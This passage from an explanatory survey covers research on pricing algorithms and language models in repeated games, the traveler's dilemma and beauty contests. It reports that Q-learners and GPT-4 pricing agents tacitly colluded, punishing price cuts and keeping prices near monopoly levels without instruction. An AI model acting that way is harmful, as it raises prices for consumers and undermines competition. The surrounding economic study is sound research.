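Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from the competitive level (0 percent) to the monopoly level (100 percent). Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, average profits ended between 70 and 90 percent. The table shows how profits varied for one representative combination.

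| Market | Profit between competitive and monopoly levels |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms that care little about the future (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

After the programs had finished learning, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single period to find out what kept prices high. The other responded by cutting its price too, and both usually returned to their earlier prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the first program lost more from the price cut than it gained. Nobody had instructed the programs to punish each other, and they could not communicate.

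This test is important because high prices can also result from poor learning. If two programs stop experimenting while both claim 4 in the small traveler's dilemma, they have failed to discover that 3 pays more. Neither is punishing the other or even responding to it. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) therefore distinguishes high prices in general from collusion, in which the firms' combined behavior keeps prices up. Like many other papers, though, it also uses "collusion" loosely for any prices above the competitive level.

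The pricing programs had mostly learned well. In about half of the sessions with the representative settings, each program's strategy was an exact best response to the other's, and programs lost an average of only 0.2 percent by not responding perfectly. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, profits fell close to the competitive level. High prices can be an equilibrium of a repeated market even when they are not an equilibrium of a single round. For the same reason, if a program with memory makes high claims in a repeated traveler's dilemma, we can't conclude that its reasoning is limited or that it would claim high in a single round.

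### Too slow to matter?

With mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) uses the example of German gas stations, where prices change about once an hour, to estimate that a million periods would take dozens of years. At one price change every hour, day and night, a million periods would take 114 years.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train their programs in simulations first. When they paired trained programs with new partners, profits fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent of the way to the monopoly level, because each original pair had developed its own way of coordinating. The new pairs then recovered most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

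Experimentation is one reason learning takes so long. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* points out that a rival that sets prices at random can't punish a price cut, so a program has no reason to keep its price high until its rival experiments less. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes research in which Q-learners that experimented enough did not collude, and a study in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to a different market. It also finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices.

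Experimenting is also expensive for a real firm, which loses money whenever it tries a bad price. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reproduces the main result but objects that researchers usually let their algorithms explore as much as they need to. It adds that many of the findings depend on the competing algorithms being alike. In an example from the review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a Q-learner that used a neural network to learn faster exploited an ordinary Q-learner instead of colluding with it.

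These objections make it unlikely that simple Q-learners would raise prices in most real markets, but they apply less to faster algorithms. There is also some evidence from actual businesses. After German gas stations began using pricing software, profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted it, according to a study cited in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023).

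### A proof for the prisoner's dilemma

Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can move from constant defection to cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their proof covers self-play, in which copies of one system play each other. In the proof, both players use the same set of estimates and remember only the previous round.

The prisoner's dilemma in the proof can be a very small traveler's dilemma, with a bonus of 4 and only two possible claims, 2 and 5. Each player gets 5 if both claim 5, and 2 if both claim 2. If only one claims 2, that player gets 6 and the other loses 2. Suppose that each round of delay multiplies the weight of a payoff by 0.6, and that the program doesn't experiment.

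The program starts by always claiming 2. Receiving 2 in every round is worth 2/(1 − 0.6), or 5, so its estimate for claiming 2 after a round of matching 2s falls toward 5. If its estimate for claiming 5 in that situation began at 6, the estimate for claiming 2 eventually drops below 6, and both players switch to claiming 5.

After a round of matching 5s, however, the program still chooses 2, so the players alternate between matching 5s and matching 2s. Starting with a round of 2s, this alternation is worth about 7.8, so the estimate for going back to 2 falls toward that value. If the estimate for staying at 5 began at 10, the program eventually chooses to stay. Both players then claim 5 in every round, which is worth 12.5.

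Game theorists call the resulting strategy win-stay, lose-shift. In this game, a player using it claims 5 if the claims matched in the previous round and 2 if they differed. If Lucy undercuts Pete, she gains a dollar in that round, but in the next round both claim 2 and she gets three dollars less than she would have.

The strategy can't last if the punishment is too small. With a bonus of 2 and claims of 2 and 3, Lucy would gain a dollar by undercutting and lose a dollar one round later. Since she values later payoffs less, undercutting would always be worthwhile.

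The starting estimates also have to fall within certain ranges, which in the example are 5 to about 7.8 for claiming 5 after matching 2s, and about 7.8 to 12.5 for claiming 5 after matching 5s. With lower starting estimates, the program would never try a higher claim.

This result depends heavily on self-play. Without experimentation, two players with the same estimates always make the same claim, so the program never learns the payoff from undercutting. Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to programs that experiment a little and learn in small steps. With high probability, these programs reach either the win-stay, lose-shift strategy or the alternating strategy. In simulations, cooperation disappeared when the programs chose the action with the lower estimated value 20 percent of the time. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes a separate theoretical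 limit on how much Q-learners can experiment and still collude in this game.

Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis, although they cite simulations in which separate learners also cooperate most of the time. A neural network they trained by self-play learned win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 training steps. These results depend on memory, since earlier theoretical work found no stable outcome in which Q-learners without it prefer to cooperate.

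### Language models that set prices

Language models can skip the long training period because they have already learned from a large amount of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 run both firms in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. Each run lasted only 300 periods. In every period, the model received up to 100 periods of past prices, along with its own firm's sales and profits and the notes it had written to itself. It then updated the notes and set a price. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or indicate that its competitor was a computer.

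The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that profit was the goal, while the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, but the instructions that only repeated the profit goal led to much higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. When asked, the model confirmed that lower prices sell more, so the extra sentence seems to have changed the model's emphasis rather than added to its information.

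When only one firm's instructions mentioned selling more, that firm charged less and earned more than its rival. It benefited from its rival's high price, just as Lucy benefits from Pete's high claim if she undercuts him.

The model often gave reasons in its notes for keeping prices up, such as avoiding a price war. A model's stated reasons may not be what causes its behavior, so Fish and colleagues tested whether these did. They went back to early points in the runs, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. Prices rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, which is the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. Erasing the notes might also have affected prices, but it can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved them in opposite directions.

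In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. They used the instructions that had led to higher prices. The average price was 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92. Average profits were only about 43 percent of the way to the monopoly level. Prices stayed above the one-shot equilibrium despite two years of progress in reasoning, but better reasoning doesn't necessarily lower prices to that level in a repeated market.

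It is less clear whether the models keep prices high because they have reasoned that doing so is profitable. Fish and colleagues don't know what in GPT-4's training led it to avoid price wars, though it may have learned to from writing about business. They also told GPT-4 that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which should make future punishment matter less to a rational seller. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under nearly the same instructions without this advice, and the model's notes mentioned price wars more often with it. But the instruction didn't specify how much less later profits were worth, so even a perfectly rational seller might have changed its price very little.

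## How do language models play the traveler's dilemma?

Besides setting prices, language models have played the traveler's dilemma itself in a few experiments, whose results seem to disagree. Two models from 2023 showed no clear preference between claiming 99 and 100. Most of the models in a 2026 study nearly always made uncooperative claims, while small models in another 2026 study made claims that averaged near the middle of the range. The three studies offered the models very different choices, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

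### Ninety-nine or a hundred

In *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024) used the traveler's dilemma as one test in their search for a model that could guide a robot working alongside a person, for example when the two carry a heavy box. The robot would have to rank its options roughly as a person would, and small differences in the situation shouldn't change that ranking.

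A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Roberts and colleagues used these probabilities to measure models' preferences, instead of asking the models for a claim. Their prompts described some options and ended in an unfinished sentence such as "A1 is". They recorded the probability of "best" as the next word, and separately the probability of "worst". If a model prefers an option, "best" should be more likely after that option's name and "worst" less likely.

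Roberts and colleagues first tested 19 models on an easy choice between options worth 5, 10 and 20 points. They shuffled the options' labels and order so that a preference for the label "A1" would not be mistaken for a preference for points. Only five models tended to favor the options with more points. The researchers also made 50 altered copies of each model by randomly switching off parts of its network. Two open models, Solar and Mistral, still favored more points in the altered copies. Both are small, with about 11 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

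The traveler's dilemma prompt described the situation and the range of claims but gave payoffs only for claims of 99 and 100. When the bonus R was 2, Solar and Mistral showed no consistent preference between the two claims. When R was 20, they showed what the study calls a partial preference for 99, meaning that only one of the two test words clearly indicated 99.

Roberts and colleagues treat the models' indifference as evidence for an explanation of human play that Roberts proposed in 2021. In this explanation, a player who isn't sure that 99 is better than 100 never rules out 100, so the elimination argument can't begin. A larger penalty makes the advantage of 99 clearer.

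The payoffs suggest a simpler reading, that Solar and Mistral seem to respond more readily to large differences in payoff than to small ones, as quantal response equilibrium assumes people do. Against an opponent who is equally likely to claim any number from 2 to 100, claiming 99 instead of 100 earns on average 3 cents more with a bonus of 2 and 39 cents more with a bonus of 20. Any player with this sensitivity would favor 99 more clearly with the larger bonus.

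This experiment can't show what either model would claim if it could choose any number. In the 1999 experiment, people's average claims fell to the middle of the range or lower when the bonus was about a fifth of the range. A model that claimed 99 at every bonus could produce the same result in this experiment as a model whose claims fell to 60. Ruling out 100 also doesn't lower a player's claim very much. A level-1 player knows that 99 is better than 100 but still claims 96 or 97 when the bonus is 2.

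The finding of indifference is also uncertain, because a statistical test can miss a real preference. The 50 altered copies of one network are much more alike than 50 people, so their agreement is weak evidence of how other models would answer.

### Six models and four claims

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models. They included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and GPT-4o, from May 2024. The models played four games: the traveler's dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and a trust game.

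In the prompt, the researchers gave each model the payoff rule, with a bonus of 2, and four actions, A0 to A3, standing for claims of 2, 3, 4 and 5. They told each model to maximize its own total points, but didn't name the game or mention travelers. The model gave a probability for each action, and the researchers' software used those probabilities to draw one. Every model played every other model and itself, and the researchers ran each pairing three times.

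In single rounds of the four games, the recent models almost always chose uncooperative actions, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but less often in the public goods game. The first column of numbers below gives each model's average payoff in a single round of the traveler's dilemma. Each player would average 2 points if both always claimed 2, and 5 points if both always claimed 5. The other columns show the results when Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules.

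| Model | Single round | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 2.58 | 3.48 | 4.72 | 4.78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.44 | 3.02 | 4.61 | 4.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 2.25 | 3.54 | 4.44 | 5.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.17 | 3.34 | 4.47 | 4.53 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.11 | 2.70 | 3.28 | 3.44 |
| GPT-4o | 1.56 | 2.37 | 2.47 | 2.31 |
| Average | 2.19 | 3.08 | 4.00 | 4.13 |

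Since the bonus only moves points between the players, the average payoff equals the average of the lower claims. An average of 2.19 therefore means that one or both players claimed the minimum of 2 in at least 81 percent of games.

GPT-4o earned the least because a player who claims more than 2 gets nothing when the other player claims 2. Its higher claims don't necessarily show goodwill, since Tewolde and colleagues found cases in their experiments where it recognized that one action was dominant but still randomized to "stay unpredictable".

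### Why a claim of 2 proves little here

It would be easy to conclude that strong models follow the equilibrium argument and people don't. But with only four claims and a bonus of 2, a player can arrive at the minimum without that argument. Suppose Lucy thinks Pete is equally likely to make any of the four claims. Her average payoffs are then:

| Lucy's claim | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.50 |
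| 3 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 2.00 |

A level-1 player therefore claims 2. A player who uses Halpern and Pass's iterated regret minimization also claims 2, since the first round of elimination leaves only 2 and 3, and the second leaves only 2.

Lucy would also need to be much more confident that Pete will claim a high number before claiming one herself. Suppose she thinks he will claim either the minimum or the maximum. In the original game, a 2 percent chance of the maximum is enough to make a high claim worthwhile. Here, a claim above 2 is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance is more than half.

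People might well have claimed 2 in this version too. The bonus is two-thirds of the difference between the lowest and highest allowed claims, the same proportion as the 80-cent bonus in the 1999 experiment. In the last rounds of that experiment, people with that bonus claimed an average of 81 cents, when the minimum was 80. They had practiced, so the comparison isn't exact, but a low claim in such a game doesn't distinguish a model from an experienced person.

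The result does count against some other possibilities. The recent models would have claimed more if they had valued the other player's points as much as their own, or if they had copied the human habit of claiming the maximum when the bonus is small, regardless of the bonus in their own game. This evidence is limited because the prompt told them to maximize their own points. A model might claim more without that instruction.

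### Giving the models a reason to claim more

The other columns of the table are more informative, because they show how the same models responded when high claims could pay.

In the repeated game, two models played each other with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one, and could see their last three rounds. If both claim 5, a player who undercuts gains 1 point once but may lose 3 points in each later round if the other responds by claiming 2. The average payoff rose to 3.08, 36 percent of the way from 2 to 5.

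Under mediation, each model proposed a rule for a mediator that would play on behalf of anyone who delegated to it. The models voted on the proposals, then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator. A good mediator claims 5 for both players if both delegate, and claims 2 for a player who delegates alone. If Pete delegates to this mediator, Lucy gets 5 points by delegating too and at most 2 by playing for herself. Mediation raised the average payoff to 4.00, which is 67 percent of the way to full cooperation.

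Contracts let players promise each other payments that depend on their actions. Again, the models proposed contracts and voted on them, and the winning contract took effect only if both players accepted it. Suppose a contract requires a player who claims less than 5 to pay 3 points to one who claims 5. A player who claims 4 against a claim of 5 would then earn 3 points instead of 6, and claiming 5 would always earn at least as much as any other claim. With the models' own contracts, the average payoff was 4.13, or 71 percent of the way from 2 to 5. Gemini without reasoning averaged more than 5 because it also collected payments from other models.

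A reputation system, in which models changed partners each round and could see each new partner's record, didn't raise average payoffs. Payoffs averaged 2.12 when models saw only the partner's own games and 2.07 when they also saw records of the partner's past opponents, both slightly below the single-round average of 2.19.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which higher-earning models gradually replaced lower-earning ones. In the single-round game, the average payoff fell to 2.00. It rose to 5.00 with repetition, mediation or contracts.

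The stronger models therefore claim more when the rules make it profitable, rather than choosing the lowest number whenever they see this payoff rule. Their written reasons, which GPT-5.2 sorted into categories, are mostly about maximizing their own points and finding an equilibrium, though these reasons may not be what caused their choices. Some models used the new rules better than others. In the traveler's dilemma, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often proposed mediators that failed to make delegation an equilibrium. Those two and GPT-5.2 also often started repeated games uncooperatively, which made it harder to establish high claims.

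None of this shows whether the models reason without limit, because a level-1 player could also see that a good contract makes a claim of 5 profitable.

### Small models over two hundred rounds

In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) gave models a wider range of claims and varied the bonus. To find out how training changes cooperation, they compared three versions of each of seven small open models (1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters). The base version had learned only to predict text. Developers then trained an instruction-tuned version on examples of good answers, and a further-trained version on human preferences or other rewards. For three of the seven models, a group other than the base model's developers did this later training.

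Two copies of the same model version played each other for 200 rounds. The researchers didn't tell the models when the game would end. They prompted them with a 99 percent chance of another round and instructed them to aim for a high long-run payoff. In each round, each model wrote a rationale and then chose a claim. There were 8, 16, 32 or 64 possible claims, starting at 2. The bonus was 1 point plus a fraction of the distance between the lowest and highest claims, and the researchers raised this fraction from 2.5 to 20 percent.

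The table gives the models' average claims, scaled so that 0 is the lowest allowed claim and 100 is the highest. In these games, the models could see up to 40 past rounds. The bottom row gives the claim the H − 2R rule predicts for a level-1 player in a single round, averaged over the four ranges and ignoring rounding to whole numbers.

| Fraction of the range in the bonus | 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
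|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 39.6 | 39.8 | 40.7 | 37.9 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 67.2 | 66.9 | 67.0 | 67.4 |
| Further-trained models | 62.6 | 62.1 | 61.4 | 60.4 |
| Level-1 player, single round | 82 | 77 | 67 | 47 |

As the bonus rises, a level-1 player's claim falls by about a third of the range, while the models' average claims hardly change. This suggests that the models ignore the bonus, but they were playing a repeated game, which weakens the evidence.

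In the largest version of the game, claims range from 2 to 65 and the bonus is 13.6. If both players are claiming 65, one can gain 12.6 points by undercutting the other. But if the other player then claims 2 for the rest of the game, the player who undercut loses 63 points in every later round, and there is a 99 percent chance of at least one more round. Two rational players could therefore keep claiming 65 even with the largest bonus in the experiment, and raising the bonus from the smallest to the largest would give them no reason to claim less.

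The level-1 rule doesn't apply to 200 rounds with the same partner, so the flat averages don't show that these models would ignore the bonus in a single round. They don't show successful long-run cooperation either, because claims averaging in the 60s leave many points unearned.

### What the averages hide

The seven models differed a great deal. These are their average claims across the four bonus levels.

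| Model family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Further-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 86 | 98 | 84 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 58 | 25 | 26 |
| InternLM2 | 37 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeekMath | 32 | 69 | 69 |
| Mistral/Zephyr | 32 | 71 | 53 |
| Llama/Tülu-3 | 27 | 83 | 71 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 62 | 67 |

Instruction tuning raised claims in six of the seven families, but in Nemotron-Cascade it cut them by more than half. Only the OLMo-3 base model changed its claims much in response to the bonus. Its average claim was about 90 at the three lower bonuses and 76 at the highest, though its claims varied considerably between runs.

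The SmolLM2 base model came closest to the equilibrium, with an average claim of 4 out of 100. It probably did not arrive at such low claims by reasoning. In each of the study's five symmetric two-action games, it chose the cooperative action about 99 percent of the time, and no obvious motive explains why it would cooperate almost always in those games and hardly at all in this one.

The order of the options might explain SmolLM2's results. Tewolde and colleagues' prompts list the cooperative action first in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, but the lowest claim first in the traveler's dilemma. That team overlaps with the *CoopShift* team, so the *CoopShift* prompts may use the same order. If they do, a model that nearly always picks the first option would produce SmolLM2's results. The DeepSeekMath and Llama base models show a milder version of the same pattern, cooperating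 in most rounds of the two-action games but making fairly low claims in the traveler's dilemma.

This could also help explain a puzzle in the overall results. In all six other games, the instruction-tuned and further-trained models cooperated less on average than the base models, but they claimed more in the traveler's dilemma. Both changes could follow if training made models less likely to pick the first option regardless of its content. This is a guess, but researchers could easily test it by reversing the order of the options.

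Model size and the details of the setup may matter too. For *The Memory Curse* (2026), several of the same researchers ran a repeated traveler's dilemma with Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model. It averaged 5.00 points in nearly every setting, which is what each player earns if both always claim 5. Another model averaged from 2.0 to 5.0 points, depending on how many past rounds it could see.

### A last round, or one of many

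Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models respond to the prospect of future rounds. They gave each model the same invented records of past play and asked for one claim. In one version of the prompt, they told the model the current round was the last. In the other, they told it that there was a 99 percent chance of another round, that later rounds would reveal the player's action, and that the goal was to maximize long-run points.

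The models' average claim was 41 when play would continue and 53 in the last round. The difference was 8 points for the base models, 11 for the instruction-tuned models and 18 for the further-trained models. In standard theory, by contrast, players have more reason to claim high when the game continues, because a low claim can provoke retaliation.

The two versions of the prompt differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused this. The goal of maximizing points may have mattered more than the promise of future rounds. Strong models with a similar goal claimed the minimum in *CoopEval*, although the minimum was a sensible choice there. The effect also depends on the game. In one about sharing a limited resource, the same instructions made models 15 percentage points more likely to show restraint.

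A true single-round test would allow a fairer comparison with the level-1 rule. Liu and colleagues ran one, giving the models no past records and not mentioning future rounds. For the traveler's dilemma, however, they report only the difference between the two trained versions. The further-trained models claimed 2.5 points more on average than the instruction-tuned models, with a standard deviation of 9.7 across the seven families. In repeated play, they claimed 5.5 points less. These differences don't show whether single-round claims were high or low, or whether they fell as the bonus rose.

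### A test that could decide the matter

The strongest models in these experiments came out in 2025, and their makers have released stronger ones since. But repeating the same experiments with newer models would tell us little about why models play as they do, because Tewolde and colleagues' game is too small to separate the main explanations, and repeated play changes what a rational player should do. A better test would have models play once, with a wide range of claims and several bonus sizes.

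The table shows how far above the minimum different players would claim at four bonuses if the highest allowed claim were 120 above the lowest, as in the 1999 experiment. The last row gives people's average claims in the final rounds of that experiment.

| Player | R = 5 | R = 20 | R = 50 | R = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the equilibrium argument | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Level-1 player | 110 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
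| Expects the maximum and undercuts it | 119 | 119 | 119 | 119 |
| Values the other player's money as its own | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| People with practice | 115 | 39 | 5 | 1 |

The right-hand column has the same ratio of bonus to range as *CoopEval*. At that ratio, a level-1 player, a practiced human and a player who follows the equilibrium argument all claim the minimum or close to it. They are much easier to tell apart when the bonus is 20.

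Varying the bonus still isn't enough, because a model's best claim depends on its opponent. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) argues that neither equilibrium play nor very deep reasoning is proof of strategic thinking. If a model expects its opponent to reason only a step or two, the equilibrium choice may be a poor response. Researchers should therefore tell the model in the prompt who its opponent is.

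Some of the opponents should be programs whose behavior is described exactly in the prompt. With a bonus of 5, the best claim is the minimum against a program that always claims the minimum, 119 above the minimum against one that always claims the maximum, and 110 or 111 above the minimum against one that picks every number equally often. If a model is trying to maximize its own points, any other claim is an error. A model that claims the minimum against all three programs is following a fixed rule instead of responding to its opponent.

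The same model should then play against a university student and against another AI model. In these games, the right claim depends on what the opponent is likely to claim, so researchers should also ask the model to predict that. They should ask before the model makes its own claim in half of the trials and afterward in the rest, because the question might prompt the model to reason more about the opponent.

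Researchers also need to disguise the game. Tewolde and colleagues removed the travelers, but a model might still recognize the payoff rule. In a new story, two repair shops could report the cost of the same job to an insurer, with permitted figures from $137 to $257. The insurer pays both shops the lower figure, then moves a fee from the shop that reported more to the one that reported less. The payoff rule is the same as in the traveler's dilemma, but the numbers don't match any famous version. The model should type its figure instead of choosing from a list, so that the order of the options can't affect the answer. Afterward, researchers could ask the model whether it recognized the game.

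Half of the prompts should tell the model to maximize its own money, and half should give it no goal. If the model makes high claims only when given no goal, that would suggest that it cares about something besides its own payoff, or has learned to imitate people who do. If it still makes high claims when told to maximize its money, even against a program that always claims the minimum, that would point to an error.

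Each model should answer every version of the prompt many times, because an average can hide a split between very high and very low claims. Fifty answers to each version would match the number of students in Goeree and Holt's one-shot experiment. With four bonuses, five opponents and two sets of instructions, that makes 2,000 claims per model, less than a quarter of the 8,586 decisions that Tewolde and colleagues collected from each model they tested.

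## Do language models depart from equilibrium in the way people do?

The traveler's dilemma experiments with language models can't settle whether models depart from equilibrium in the way people do, because the experiments gave players very few claims to choose from or ran for many rounds. Researchers have compared models with people more directly in other games where players must reason about each other's reasoning.

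A model could resemble people in its average choice, in how much its choices vary, or in how they change when the payoffs change. It can match people in one of these ways but not the others. In the traveler's dilemma, for example, a program could always claim the average amount that people claim at one particular bonus. It would match their average at that bonus, but its claims would not vary as people's do or fall as the bonus rises.

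The best-supported similarity between language models and people is in how their choices respond to payoffs, though it appears only in some models and under some conditions. Models' average choices occasionally match people's, but a single model hardly ever reproduces the variation between people.

### Matching the average

In the beauty contest, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, often two-thirds, wins. If the others pick at random and average 50, the best guess is about 33. If they all guess 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to the equilibrium at 0.

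People stop reasoning early. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, their first guesses averaged 36.7 when the fraction was two-thirds. *Strategizing with AI* and several later papers use this figure as the human baseline, but the average varies with who plays. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026), participants' suggested numbers averaged 36.6, compared with 43.9 in the earlier experiment it repeated.

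In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2024 play 16 versions of the game 50 times each. Researchers had already run all 16 versions with people. The prompt described the other players and told the model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as they did. The table gives average guesses in four of the versions. The second row is the winning fraction of the human average, roughly the best guess against those people.

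| Player | Students, two-thirds | Students, one-half | First-year economics students, two-thirds | Game theory conference audiences, two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36.7 | 27.1 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Best guess against those people | 24.5 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 13.4 | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.8 | 10.3 | 22.8 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.0 | 14.7 | 22.6 | 4.1 |
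| GPT-4o | 21.2 | 16.9 | 23.7 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.7 | 42.1 | 41.8 | 37.8 |

Every model except Llama guessed closer to the equilibrium than people did. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* concludes from this research that models often lose because they play "too smart". The averages only partly support this. Against the students in the first column, Claude's average guess was about 7 below the best guess, while the average person's was 12 above it. Against first-year economics students, Claude and both versions of GPT-4o guessed slightly too high. All four models guessed clearly too low only against the game theory audiences. These models often forecast better than the people they faced, although an average close to the best guess doesn't guarantee many wins, because a winner has to beat every other player in the group.

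In the two-player version, the lower number always wins, so 0 can never lose, and choosing a higher number is a mistake whatever the player expects the opponent to do. In the original experiment, only 10 percent of students and 37 percent of an audience at economics and psychology conferences chose 0. Against students, the four models that usually guessed low averaged between 21 and 26, and Llama averaged 45. The students had averaged 36. The models therefore made the same kind of mistake as people, though the prompt may have encouraged it by stating that they were no more skilled than their opponents.

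Other models have guessed higher than people. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* places its simulated players between level 0 and level 1, which means they reasoned less deeply than the people in earlier experiments. But repeated play moved their guesses toward equilibrium in much the same way as it did people's.

The results also change direction in the 11–20 money request game. Each player requests a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount, plus 20 more if the request is exactly one less than the other player's. A player who expects the other to request 20 should request 19, a player who expects 19 should request 18, and so on.

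Gao, Burtch and colleagues ran this game 1,000 times with each of eight models in early 2024 (*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, 2024). Apart from GPT-3.5, the advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20. The 108 people in the original experiment typically asked for 17, two or three steps further down the chain.

The models were also further from equilibrium. No pair of fixed requests is stable, because once requests fall to 11, asking for 20 pays more. In equilibrium, players randomize so that every request from 15 to 20 pays 20 shekels on average. They ask for 20 shekels 5 percent of the time, 19 10 percent, 18 15 percent, 17 20 percent, and 16 and 15 25 percent each. The average request is 16.75, close to the typical human request, and players ask for 19 or 20 only 15 percent of the time.

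Familiarity may explain some of the difference between the two games. Gao and colleagues found that models could recite the instructions for the beauty contest 75 to 100 percent of the time, but almost never those for the 11–20 game. A request of 19 also doesn't prove that a model can reason only one step, since 19 is the right request for a player who expects the opponent to request 20. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) removes this ambiguity by telling newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, how many steps their opponent reasons. In another condition, the models see only the opponent's past choices and must infer the number of steps.

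Average cooperation rates vary even more than guesses and requests. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Across the ten games that measured cooperation, the rates ran from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. With a range this wide, some models are bound to come close to the human rate, which is about 37 percent in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Ministral 14B cooperated 37.5 percent of the time, but most of its games lasted ten rounds, so the two rates are not very comparable.

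The models at the two extremes also faced different opponents. The most expensive models, including Opus 4.6, played only against fixed programs, while the cheaper ones also played each other. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for opponents of the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. But the models still differed widely in rounds that followed cooperation by the opponent. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93 percent of those rounds, Haiku 4.5 in 69 percent and GPT-5 Nano in 2 percent.

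Affonso finds that a model's developer is the best predictor of how much it cooperates, but a weak guide to any particular model. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 54 percent and Google's from 8 to 57 percent. Newer models also don't move steadily toward the human rate. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time. Google's rate rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, but was only 36 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

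### Matching the spread between people

People differ in how they reason, but running one model many times is more like asking one person the same question repeatedly. In the two-thirds beauty contest with students, GPT-4o's guesses had a standard deviation of only 4.7.

Gao and colleagues tested eight language models in the 11–20 game, and each model's distribution of answers differed significantly from the human one. GPT-3.5's requests covered every level of reasoning and varied more than people's, so too little variety doesn't explain every model's difference.

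Gao and colleagues then tried to make the models' answers more like people's. They collected responses from 143 Americans, along with details such as age, income and religion, and had the models play characters with those details. This did not make the answers more varied. When the prompts included a few sample answers, the models mostly copied them.

One attempt did work, in which Gao and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on the choices and reasons from the original experiment. Afterward, a statistical test could no longer distinguish its requests from people's. But the training data included the answers, so this doesn't show that the model could reproduce human variety in an unfamiliar game. Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on a large collection of human experiments, made varied requests, but they didn't match the human pattern.

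Making a language model's output more random does not reproduce the differences between people. In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo also varied the models' training, numerical precision, prompt and temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. None of the 360 combinations reproduced the human distribution of contributions in a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot.

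Raising the temperature widened the spread around a single typical answer, whereas human answers cluster around several. In the beauty contest, the largest Qwen model guessed almost exactly 44.4 at every temperature. Pooling answers from models with different settings worked better, raising Teo's measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. Answers from a mixture of models may therefore vary more like those of a human group than answers from many copies of one model do, although a similar amount of variation doesn't show that the mixture contains the same kinds of player as the human group.

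A model is also easier to exploit if its claims don't vary. If every copy makes the same claim in the traveler's dilemma, an opponent who knows this can undercut it by exactly one dollar, even if the model's average claim matches people's.

### Matching the response to changed payoffs

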